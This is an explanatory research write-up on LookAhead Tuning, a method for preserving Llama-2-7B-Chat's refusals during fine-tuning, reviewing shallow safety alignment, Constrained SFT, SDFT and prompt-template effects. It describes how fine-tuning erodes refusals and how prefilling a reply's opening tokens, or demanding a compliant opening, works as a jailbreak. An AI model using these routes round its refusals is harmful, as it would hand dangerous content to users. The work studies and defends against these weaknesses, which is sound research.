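# LookAhead Tuning: keeping a language model's refusals during fine-tuning by previewing the start of each answer

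## Why fine-tuning weakens refusals, and why the first tokens matter

LookAhead Tuning is a way to fine-tune a language model on a new task while keeping its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *LookAhead Tuning*. The method changes only the training data, adding the first words of each answer to its prompt in the hope that fine-tuning will then change the model's own opening words very little.

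A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the reply so far. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the reply and repeats the step. The opening of a reply therefore affects everything after it.

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on examples of a particular task, each a prompt $I$ with a reference answer $O$ made of tokens $o_1, \dots, o_n$. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over the answer tokens:

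$$\mathcal{L}(O \mid I, \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(o_t \mid I, o_{<t})$$

Each term measures how improbable one token of the answer was under the model. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of this sum (how the loss changes as each weight changes) and adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Improbable tokens tend to produce large gradients, so the weights change most when the training answers differ from what the model would usually write.

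To see how far training has moved a model, researchers compare its next-token probabilities $P$ with another model's, $Q$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Measuring it at each position in a reply shows where training changed the model.

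Models learn to refuse fairly late in training. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, will often answer a harmful request. Developers then add instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. Meta used both on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model in most of the experiments below. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the resulting refusals depend on, and the loss above has no term to protect those refusals.

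### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless answers can also weaken a model's refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first posted in October 2023. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, in a test set now called HEx-PHI. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and a reply counted as harmful if it scored 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the rate from 0.6% to 12.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on Alpaca through OpenAI's own service, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the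 damage worse.

Later open models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two such models on just 100 Alpaca examples. Harmful replies on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training was aggressive, with five passes over the data at two and a half times the learning rate Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used for Llama-2. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also fell from 68.6 to 55.0. Gentler training can delay the loss of refusals. With LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, the same Llama model's rate of harmful replies was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school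 mathematics problems.

How much of its refusal behavior a model loses may also depend on how closely the fine-tuning task resembles its safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by building their own safety-trained models, because developers rarely publish their safety-training data. They trained Llama-2 base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. Some versions used the safety examples whose internal representations were closest to those of the later task data, and others used the furthest. They then fine-tuned each version on the task.

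Safety data that resembled the task data usually gave weaker refusals. In one test, Llama-2-13B was trained with 5,000 safety examples and fine-tuned on SAMSum, a dataset of messenger conversations with summaries. Afterward, 80.3% of its replies were harmful with similar safety data and 70.0% with dissimilar data. This gap somewhat overstates the effect of similarity during fine-tuning, because the versions with similar data already averaged 16.7% harmful replies before any task training, against 10.3% for those with dissimilar data. There was also an exception to the pattern: on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca as the task, a random selection did worse than the similar one. The quantity of safety data seems to matter more than its similarity. When Hsiung and colleagues used their full set of about 7,700 examples on the 13B model, 53.3% of its replies after SAMSum were harmful.

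### Shallow safety alignment

LookAhead Tuning builds on an explanation from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and called this shallow safety alignment.

Llama-2-7B-Chat opens its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of HEx-PHI requests. To measure how much refusal depends on these openings, the researchers wrote the first words of the reply and let the model continue. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests without a supplied opening. That fell to 16.4% when the reply began "I cannot" and to 2.1% when it began "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model has learned from ordinary prose that a reply that begins by declining usually continues to decline.

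Safety training can therefore produce refusals by teaching the model only how to begin one, because the model already tends to continue a refusal once it has started. To test whether this had happened in real models, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma at each token of a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They attributed this to the training procedure. People who write example refusals do not begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses from its first word almost never gets a penalty for what it would have written after a different start.

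Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of the loss in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Suppose that past a certain position the base model gives the next token of a refusal a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Changing the weights then barely changes the model's probabilities there, because their gradient is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how fast the model's raw scores can change. Nearly all the learning therefore happens on the tokens that start the refusal. The assumption is too strong as stated. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token climbs steeply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, so the derivation supports only a tendency for learning to concentrate on the first tokens.

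Fine-tuning also changes the model's predictions most at these same few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tracked the loss, the gradient size and the KL divergence from the original model at each position. All three were largest at the first tokens, and the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps. For harmless data, the researchers plotted only the gradients. These were again much larger at the start of the answer, both on SAMSum, a summarization dataset, and on SQL Create Context, which turns questions into database queries.

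One possible explanation is that chat models have learned to open helpful replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a task dataset have no such opening. The model therefore assigns those answers' first tokens a low probability, and training makes large corrections that may also weaken the refusals that begin at the same positions. Gradients on two datasets do not prove this hypothesis, but the timing is consistent with it. On SAMSum, the rate of harmful replies reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after a full run of more than 600. LookAhead Tuning addresses this mismatch by making the start of the answer predictable from the prompt.

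Guo and colleagues think a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but that fine-tuning breaks the step in the last layers that turns this into a refusal. When they decoded the intermediate layers after fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still rose through the network, but a signal for complying overtook it. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model restored 96.9% of the lost margin between the two signals, though a high figure is expected because that state almost entirely determines the output. They had first tested a popular explanation, that the damage comes from a minority of harmless examples whose gradients conflict with the safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict still led to 52.7% harmful replies, against 76.2% for a random 100, so conflict worsens the damage but is not necessary for it.

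This account is compatible with the one about first tokens. Guo and colleagues took their layer measurements at the first token of the reply, and they also found that opening with a refusal restores much of the safety. In a damaged Llama-3.1 model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples beforehand, starting the reply with an apology cut harmful replies from 59.6% to 2.1%. In one that had received only 256, the same opening cut them from 85.7% to 34.9%, so many replies were still harmful.

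Not all safety training has to be shallow. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a KL divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the reply on safety data. In such a model, guarding the first five tokens would protect a much smaller share of what the safety training changed. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but it relies on the 2024 paper for that claim.

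### Constrained SFT: holding the first tokens in place

If so much depends on the first tokens, keeping them close to the original model during fine-tuning ought to preserve refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues tried this with a modified loss, Constrained SFT (for supervised fine-tuning). For a prompt $x$ with answer $y$, training minimises the average over the dataset of

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)$$

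Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ is a constant the researcher chooses for each position. The fraction inside the logarithm, denoted $r$, measures how many times more likely the training token has become since fine-tuning began.

The gradient makes the effect easier to see. For each token it equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight, which simplifies to

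$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so $r = 1$, the weight is 1, and training proceeds exactly as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the model learns the token, $r$ grows and the weight shrinks. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, its weight with $\beta_t = 2$ is about 0.02, so it has almost no further influence on the model. The weight is 0.48 with $\beta_t = 0.5$ and 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$.

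At the extremes, a very small $\beta_t$ gives back the ordinary cross-entropy loss plus a constant. A very large one gives a loss close to $2\max(-\log r,\, 0)$, which is zero as soon as the token is at least as likely as it was in the original model, so training has no reason to push it further. (Liu and colleagues restate the objective with $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, but their printed formula cannot be right. At $\beta_t = 0$, where it should reduce to ordinary fine-tuning, it gives a loss of zero for every answer.)

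Qi, Panda and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five and 0.1 for the rest. The low value lets fine-tuning change the model's predictions for later tokens more freely, which is necessary for learning the task. With $\beta_t = 2$ for every token, accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 2.1%.

They also used the usual warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Since every weight starts at 1, the constraint does nothing at the beginning, and full-sized early steps could break the refusals before the constraint takes effect. In the main comparison, only Constrained SFT had this warm-up, but a separate test covered all the combinations. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful replies on HEx-PHI, then the task score. The task score is accuracy for GSM8K. For the other two tasks,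 it is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

| Training | SAMSum | SQL Create Context | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 / 25.5 | 1.5 / 14.9 | 1.5 / 25.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.4 / 51.7 | 15.4 / 99.1 | 3.3 / 41.7 |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 3.8 / 51.9 | 3.3 / 99.1 | 2.9 / 41.6 |
| Constrained SFT, no warm-up | 23.1 / 50.2 | 2.0 / 98.6 | 3.1 / 37.2 |
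| Constrained SFT, with warm-up | 3.2 / 50.1 | 3.2 / 98.5 | 2.0 / 37.4 |

In the main comparison, Constrained SFT cut harmful replies after fine-tuning on SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.2% and lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.6 points. Harmful replies were already rare after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and Constrained SFT cut them from 3.3% to 2.0%. It also lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, losing about a quarter of what fine-tuning had gained. Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum barely affected the other model tested, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, whose harmful replies rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

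The middle rows of the table show that, on SAMSum, warm-up without the constraint brought harmful replies down to 3.8%, while the constraint without warm-up left them at 23.1%. Qi, Panda and colleagues concluded that the improvement comes mostly from their objective. That holds for training on harmful examples, where ordinary fine-tuning with warm-up still ended at 89.4% and Constrained SFT with warm-up at 4.6%. For summaries, the ten warm-up steps accounted for nearly all the improvement. This still fits the idea that large early corrections cause the damage, but it makes Constrained SFT an unreliable baseline, because on a dataset like SAMSum it can look excellent or useless depending on how the first ten steps go.

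## How LookAhead Tuning works and whether its explanation holds

Liu and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, posted their paper on 24 March 2025 and revised it that September. It appeared in February 2026 in the proceedings of WSDM '26, a conference on web search and data mining (pages 1190 to 1194). Ningyu Zhang and Huajun Chen are authors on the first version but not on the published one, which includes Bryan Hooi and Shumin Deng of the National University of Singapore.

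### Two ways to preview an answer

The method edits the training examples before fine-tuning starts. In true answer preview, the first $m$ tokens of the reference answer go at the end of the prompt, after a short connecting phrase. With $\oplus$ for joining two pieces of text, the new prompt is

$$I' = I \oplus \text{“The answer begins with: ”} \oplus o_{\le m}$$

The answer itself stays as it was. Liu and colleagues used $m = 6$ in their main experiments.

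A true preview gives away the start of the answer, so the model gets less practice at writing that part on its own. Virtual answer preview avoids this by using a stock phrase $P$, "Let's solve this problem.", which goes into both the prompt and the answer:

$$I' = I \oplus \text{“The answer begins with: ”} \oplus P, \qquad O' = P \oplus O$$

Liu and colleagues illustrate the two variants with a GSM8K problem about Joy, who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and wants to know how long 120 pages will take. Here "[problem]" stands for the full question.

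| Form | Training prompt | Training answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | [problem] | In one hour, there are 3 sets of 20 minutes. … |
| True preview | [problem] The answer begins with: In one hour, there are | In one hour, there are 3 sets of 20 minutes. … |
| Virtual preview | [problem] The answer begins with: Let's solve this problem. | Let's solve this problem. In one hour, there are 3 sets of 20 minutes. … |

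LookAhead Tuning changes only the training examples. In the code that Liu and colleagues released, one script rewrites the examples, and the ordinary fine-tuning script then runs on the new files. The loss is the usual cross-entropy over every token of the answer, including the previewed ones. After fine-tuning, users prompt the model as usual, without adding a preview or the connecting phrase.

### Why a preview might protect refusals

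Llama-2-7B-Chat would probably open its reply to Joy's problem with something friendly, so it gives the reference answer's first word, "In", a low probability. If, for illustration, a preview raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls from 3.91 to 0.11. The token's effect on the weight update also shrinks, though by a smaller factor. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct token's raw score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it drops from 0.98 to 0.10. The losses and gradients for the other previewed tokens should shrink in the same way, and training proceeds as usual from the seventh token on.

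The virtual variant also moves the task answer further into the reply. "Let's solve this problem." takes up roughly seven tokens, so the word "In" comes at about the eighth position. If the model still gives that word a low probability, the large correction happens there. By that point a reply has normally started to either refuse or comply, so a change in the model's predictions should matter less for safety.

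All this assumes that the preview makes the model assign high probability to the previewed words as the start of its answer. A chat model that reads "The answer begins with: In one hour, there are" might still start with a greeting, or might carry on from where the preview stops and write "3 sets". In either case, the first training steps would have to teach it to copy the preview. It should learn this quickly, since every example has the same format. But in the SAMSum experiment of Qi, Panda and colleagues, most of the damage to refusals happened within ten steps. The conference paper does not include a plot of the loss on the previewed tokens during those steps, which would show how much the preview reduces the early corrections.

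### Does a preview act like a large $\beta_t$?

Liu and colleagues describe their method as an implicit form of Constrained SFT, the modified loss that holds a reply's first tokens close to the original model. In their account, a preview simulates a large $\beta_t$ on the early tokens, and the later tokens have $\beta_t = 0$, which means ordinary fine-tuning. Their version of the constrained loss, as printed in the preprint of the conference paper, is

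$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max(0, \ell_t), \qquad \ell_t = \log P_\theta(o_t \mid I, o_{<t}) - \beta_t \log P_{\theta_0}(o_t \mid I, o_{<t})$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original model's weights. The formula must be a misprint: besides giving zero loss at $\beta_t = 0$, it does roughly the opposite of holding a token in place at $\beta_t = 1$. It ignores a token that has become less likely than it was in the original model, and it rewards training for pushing a token that has become more likely even higher.

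Moving the minus sign inside the maximum gives a loss that fits their description:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \max(0, -\ell_t)$$

At $\beta_t = 0$ this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger values, training raises a token's probability only until it reaches the original probability to the power $\beta_t$. A token that started at 0.02 could rise to about 0.14 with $\beta_t = 0.5$, but with $\beta_t = 1$ training would raise its probability only if it fell below 0.02. The misprint does not affect the results for LookAhead Tuning, which never uses this loss.

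Even with the corrected formula, the comparison is only partly right. A large $\beta_t$ and a successful preview both leave the first tokens with little gradient, but they do so differently. A large $\beta_t$ limits how far training can raise a token's probability on the unmodified prompt, the kind people will use. A preview sets no such limit. It makes the token probable by adding text to the end of the prompt, so training has little left to correct. The loss never measures how the model would begin its reply without that text. Those openings can still shift, because the later tokens train the same weights, and nothing in the method reverses the shift.

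A preview could work better than the constraint at the start of training. Constrained SFT needs a warm-up because its constraint has no effect at first, but a preview would keep the corrections small from the first step if the model follows it from then on.

### The evidence for the mechanism

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between fine-tuned models and the original on the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. LookAhead Tuning gave a clearly lower divergence than ordinary fine-tuning at two and four tokens, but was similar to the baselines at six and eight.

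The harmful requests had no previews attached, so the protection carries over to ordinary prompts, which the loss alone could not guarantee. The result is weaker evidence of why the protection works. The original model refuses nearly every HEx-PHI request, usually with one of two stock openings. A fine-tuned model that still refuses will tend to use the same openings, and so have a low divergence at the first tokens, regardless of what preserved its refusals. The low divergence and the high refusal rate therefore measure nearly the same thing.

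The position of the effect also doesn't quite fit the explanation. The true variant previews six tokens and the virtual one about seven, so one might expect some benefit at the sixth token. Perhaps there was little to gain there, because fine-tuning changes the later tokens much less even without a preview.

Liu and colleagues also state as a general rule that the more a model's first tokens diverge from the original model's, the more safety it loses. They write this as a correlation coefficient below zero and call it a theoretical framework, but they do not derive it or give a value for the coefficient. The rule is better read as a summary of earlier experiments. It also can't be exact, because a model that switched from "I cannot" to "I apologize" would diverge a lot and be just as safe.

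In another test they varied the number of true answer tokens in the preview. Longer previews made the model safer, both when it received harmful requests directly and when the first few tokens of its reply were supplied for it, but task performance tended to fall. Their explanation predicts this, but a longer preview also leaves fewer surprising tokens to learn from, and a model that learns less from fine-tuning will probably lose less of its safety training too. This alternative can't explain why the virtual variant also protects refusals, because that variant puts none of the task answer in the prompt.

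Liu and colleagues also tried two other phrases in the virtual variant. "Let's deal with this situation." worked about as well as the original phrase. The nonsense string "dadjalsasdfghkjzmnb" worked slightly worse, which they attribute to its lack of meaning. So the wording matters little, which gives some support to the idea that predictability is what counts. A chat model would almost never open a reply with the nonsense string unprompted, but it can copy it from the prompt. The test does not show whether the preview is necessary, because each phrase appeared in both the prompt and the answer.

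### A rival explanation

Every training prompt in LookAhead Tuning ends with the same connecting phrase and a preview, but prompts in actual use have neither. The model might therefore learn to answer in the new way partly in response to that ending. A harmful request lacks the ending, so the model would reply more as it did before fine-tuning. If so, any distinctive text that appeared only in training might protect refusals, even if it didn't reveal how the answer starts.

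The new behavior can't depend entirely on the added text, because without it the fine-tuned models keep most of their improvement on the task. A partial dependence could still preserve many refusals.

The best evidence on this comes from *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), in which Lyu, Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when a model is fine-tuned with one prompt template and used with another. A prompt template is the fixed text that a developer puts around each user's question. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with each of several templates, then tested every model with several templates. Their safety test, DirectHarm4, has 400 harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models often do badly. GPT-4 graded the replies on the same scale as for HEx-PHI.

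Their main recommendation is to fine-tune without a safety prompt (an instruction to be helpful, honest and safe) and to add one when the model goes into use. This gave 1.08% harmful replies, against 18.08% when the safety prompt was present both times. That is useful advice for developers, but it doesn't say much about LookAhead Tuning, because a safety prompt at use time can discourage harmful replies by itself. The more relevant runs are those with extra text in training and a plain prompt in use:

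| Text added to the training prompts only | Harmful replies (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 2.75 | 20.32 |
| No added text | 11.00 | 33.39 |
| Llama 2's safety prompt | 6.83 | 31.59 |
| The standard Alpaca template | 8.08 | 15.57 |
| Safety reminders before and after the question | 12.42 | 30.33 |
| An example of a refused harmful request | 19.17 | 27.60 |

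The result with Llama 2's safety prompt best supports the rival explanation. Using the prompt only in training removed about half of the increase in harmful replies and kept 86% of the gain in accuracy. The Alpaca template also reduced harmful replies, but the model then scored below the original model on GSM8K, so much of what it had learned seems to have depended on the template. The safety reminders, which like LookAhead's added text come partly after the question, made no clear difference, because the gap from the run with no added text was smaller than the variation between random seeds. With the example refusal, the model became considerably less safe.

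The effect of a training-only safety prompt also varies with the model and the task. When Lyu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, the prompt raised the rate of harmful replies from 22.75% to 36.25%. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on OpenOrca, a large instruction-following dataset, the prompt lowered the rate from 36.25% to 18.50% but also removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 58.42%, compared with 65.74% after training on plain prompts and 56.61% for the original model.

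So a mismatch between training and use can protect refusals, but it does so unreliably and sometimes makes the model much worse at the task. This makes it doubtful that the mismatch alone explains why LookAhead Tuning works. The comparison is loose, however, because three of the four added texts are about safety, and a model trained on arithmetic after a safety instruction may learn something about such instructions that it would not learn from a neutral phrase.

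Inoculation prompting, another method, uses the rival idea deliberately. It adds an instruction to some training prompts that asks for an unwanted behavior, such as a logical fallacy, in the hope that the model will link the behavior to the instruction and not show it otherwise. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation prompting with ordinary fine-tuning and four other methods, including conditional fine-tuning, which puts a special control token in front of every prompt. They then tested the models with five jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

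Vennemeyer and colleagues report that when the amount of training was large, vulnerability to jailbreaks grew more slowly with conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting than with ordinary fine-tuning. Their averages over all amounts of training don't show this advantage on GSM8K. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.5% after conditional fine-tuning and 10.1% after inoculation prompting, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the other three datasets, neither method differed from ordinary fine-tuning by more than 1.2 points. The researchers call their explanations hypotheses.

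These results give the rival explanation little support but don't refute it. Conditional fine-tuning includes the control token both in training and in use, so the model can't be protected by text that is missing in use. The tested version of inoculation prompting changed only half the training prompts, and the other half looked just like the prompts in use, whereas LookAhead Tuning changes every training prompt.

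### The missing controls

Two more training runs would do much to distinguish between these explanations. In one, every training prompt would end with the same fixed sentence, which would reveal nothing about the answer. If refusals survived as well as they do with a preview, the protection would come from adding text to the prompt rather than from previewing the answer. If refusals weakened as much as they do in ordinary fine-tuning, that would be strong evidence against the rival explanation.

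The other run would add "Let's solve this problem." to the start of each answer and leave the prompts unchanged. The model would soon learn to expect this fixed phrase, and the task answer would still start at about the eighth token. If this run also preserved refusals, moving the answer later would be enough to protect them in the virtual variant. The run might instead weaken refusals further by teaching the model to open every reply with a cooperative phrase, in which case the preview would have a clear purpose. The true variant doesn't move the answer, so its effect would still need a separate explanation.

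Another test, which needs no new training, would add LookAhead's connecting phrase and preview to harmful requests and compare how often the fine-tuned and original models refuse. If the new behavior is linked to that text, the fine-tuned model should refuse much less often when the text is present. The test would also check whether the method makes a model easier to manipulate with prompts that dictate how its answer begins. It might, because LookAhead Tuning trains the model on thousands of examples in which the prompt does this and the answer begins that way. One of the jailbreaks used by Vennemeyer and colleagues tells the model to start its response with "Sure, I am happy to help!" The safety tests in the conference paper use either direct harmful requests or replies whose first tokens are already supplied, so they would not detect this weakness.

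## What the experiments measured and found

The published results for LookAhead Tuning come from one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on GSM8K (measuring accuracy) and SAMSum (measuring ROUGE-1). Each time, they trained for three passes over the data, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 64 examples. Qi, Panda and colleagues used the same settings for Constrained SFT, and Liu and colleagues based their code partly on that team's, so the two sets of results should be comparable.

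Both safety tests used the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. For the raw safe rate (RSR), the model received each request directly. For the jailbreak safe rate (JSR), the reply already started with three tokens that weren't a refusal, and the model had to continue from there. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can supply an opening like this. As in the earlier HEx-PHI tests, GPT-4 scored the replies, and only a score of 5 out of 5 counted as unsafe.

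Supplying three tokens of a harmful answer is a fairly mild attack. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe replies to 9.7% of the requests in this test. When Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied five tokens, the same model's rate was 42.1%, and with ten tokens it was 51.5%. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because they sampled replies at random while Liu and colleagues always took the most probable token. But JSR would probably be a good deal worse for every method if it were measured with ten tokens.

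### The self-distillation baseline

Besides ordinary fine-tuning and Constrained SFT, Liu and colleagues compared their method with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which comes from Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. SDFT rests on a similar diagnosis: fine-tuning makes a model forget because the training answers are unlike anything it would write itself. The remedy is to have the model rewrite them. Before training, the original model gets each prompt $I$ together with its reference answer $O$, and an instruction to write its own response using the reference as a guide. A rewritten mathematics solution may go wrong, so a script compares the final answers and keeps the reference solution if they differ:

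$$\tilde{O} \sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid I, O), \qquad O' = \begin{cases} \tilde{O} & \text{if the final answers of } \tilde{O} \text{ and } O \text{ match} \\ O & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training then uses the ordinary loss on $O'$, with the prompt unchanged. SDFT makes the whole answer more predictable to the model, while a preview makes only the opening more predictable.

In their own tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Yang and colleagues got higher accuracy on GSM8K with SDFT (34.4%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (31.9%), and safer replies. Their safety figures can't be compared with those below, although they also call their measures raw safe rate and jailbreak safe rate. They took harmful requests from a different collection, AdvBench, and scored replies by matching keywords. Their jailbreak added a string of text to the request instead of supplying an opening.

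### The results

All figures are percentages except ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 100. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | GSM8K RSR | GSM8K JSR | GSM8K accuracy | SAMSum RSR | SAMSum JSR | SAMSum ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.39 | 90.30 | 26.69 | 99.39 | 90.30 | 25.07 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.67 | 46.97 | 42.91 | 69.09 | 30.61 | 52.74 |
| SDFT | 96.06 | 61.21 | 34.32 | 92.73 | 52.73 | 30.89 |
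| Constrained SFT | 98.79 | 50.30 | 35.56 | 69.70 | 36.06 | 50.06 |
| LookAhead, true preview | 98.48 | 60.61 | 38.21 | 94.85 | 49.39 | 51.08 |
| LookAhead, virtual preview | 99.39 | 62.42 | 40.79 | 96.67 | 56.67 | 51.69 |

The clearest success was on direct requests after training on SAMSum, where the model gave unsafe replies to 102 of the 330 requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 17 with the true preview and 11 with the virtual preview. Averaged over the two tasks, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the RSR from 99.39 to 82.88, and the virtual variant raised it to 98.03, recovering about 92% of the loss. Nearly all of the recovery came from SAMSum. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the number of unsafe replies only from 2 to 11, so there was little to recover.

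When the attacker supplies the opening of the answer, the protection is much weaker. The average JSR was 90.30 for the original model, 38.79 after ordinary fine-tuning and 59.55 with the virtual preview, so the method recovered only about 40% of what fine-tuning had lost. The share of unsafe replies rose from about 10% in the original model to about 40% with the virtual preview. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "may still introduce slight shifts in model alignment", which is fair for the results on direct requests but too mild for this fourfold rise. The weaker protection is roughly what one would expect, since the method targets the first few tokens and the attacker writes three of them.

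The virtual variant kept about 87% of the gain from fine-tuning on GSM8K and 96% on SAMSum, compared with 71% and 94% for the true variant. Ordinary fine-tuning had a better task score than the virtual variant on both datasets, although Liu and colleagues describe the virtual variant as ranking first on all metrics. On GSM8K the difference was 2.12 points, or 28 of the 1,319 test problems.

SDFT came close to LookAhead Tuning on safety but did badly on the tasks. Its ROUGE-1 on SAMSum was less than six points above the original model's. That score may understate the quality of its summaries, because ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the human summary and SDFT trains the model on summaries in the model's own words. On GSM8K, where style matters less, SDFT's accuracy was almost identical to the figure in the original SDFT paper, but ordinary fine-tuning scored 42.91% in the LookAhead Tuning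 paper and 31.9% in the SDFT paper. Yang and colleagues trained with LoRA for the SDFT paper, while Liu and colleagues seem to have trained all the weights for LookAhead Tuning, which would explain the gap.

SDFT may have another advantage, preserving general helpfulness, which these measures don't cover. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare their models' answers to 805 general instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat won 66.0% of the comparisons. After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K it won 23.4%, and after SDFT it won 66.7%. The conference paper on LookAhead Tuning has no test of general helpfulness, so it's unclear whether a preview preserves anything besides refusals.

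### Small margins

Some methods score too close together to rank. On GSM8K the virtual variant's JSR is 1.21 points above SDFT's, a difference of 4 requests out of 330. On SAMSum the lead is 13 requests. The true variant is behind SDFT on both tasks, with an average JSR of 55.00 against 56.97.

Liu and colleagues give one figure per method and don't mention repeated runs. Taking the most probable token each time makes a given model's replies repeatable, but training again with the examples in another order would produce a slightly different model. Qi, Panda and colleagues repeated their measurements three times and found a standard deviation of 2.5 points in the rate of harmful replies after ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum. The limited number of requests also adds uncertainty, since a rate near 60% measured on 330 requests has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A lead of 1.21 points is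 therefore almost no evidence that one method is better, and I would not be surprised if a repeat reversed the 3.94-point lead on SAMSum. The 27.58-point improvement in RSR over ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum is far too large to be noise of this kind.

### A puzzling result for Constrained SFT

Constrained SFT barely improved safety on SAMSum in these experiments, although it protects the first tokens directly and so ought to be the hardest baseline to beat. Its RSR was 69.70, only two requests better than ordinary fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues, however, reported 3.2% harmful replies for the same model, dataset and method. That corresponds to an RSR of 96.8, which would roughly match the virtual variant's 96.67. The task scores don't explain the difference, since ROUGE-1 was about 50.1 in both papers.

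General differences between the two teams' experiments can explain only part of the 27-point gap between their figures for Constrained SFT. After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, both teams found 3.3% harmful replies. After ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, Liu and colleagues found 30.9% and Qi, Panda and colleagues found 23.4%, so Liu and colleagues' training or testing was somewhat harsher, but this difference is under 8 points.

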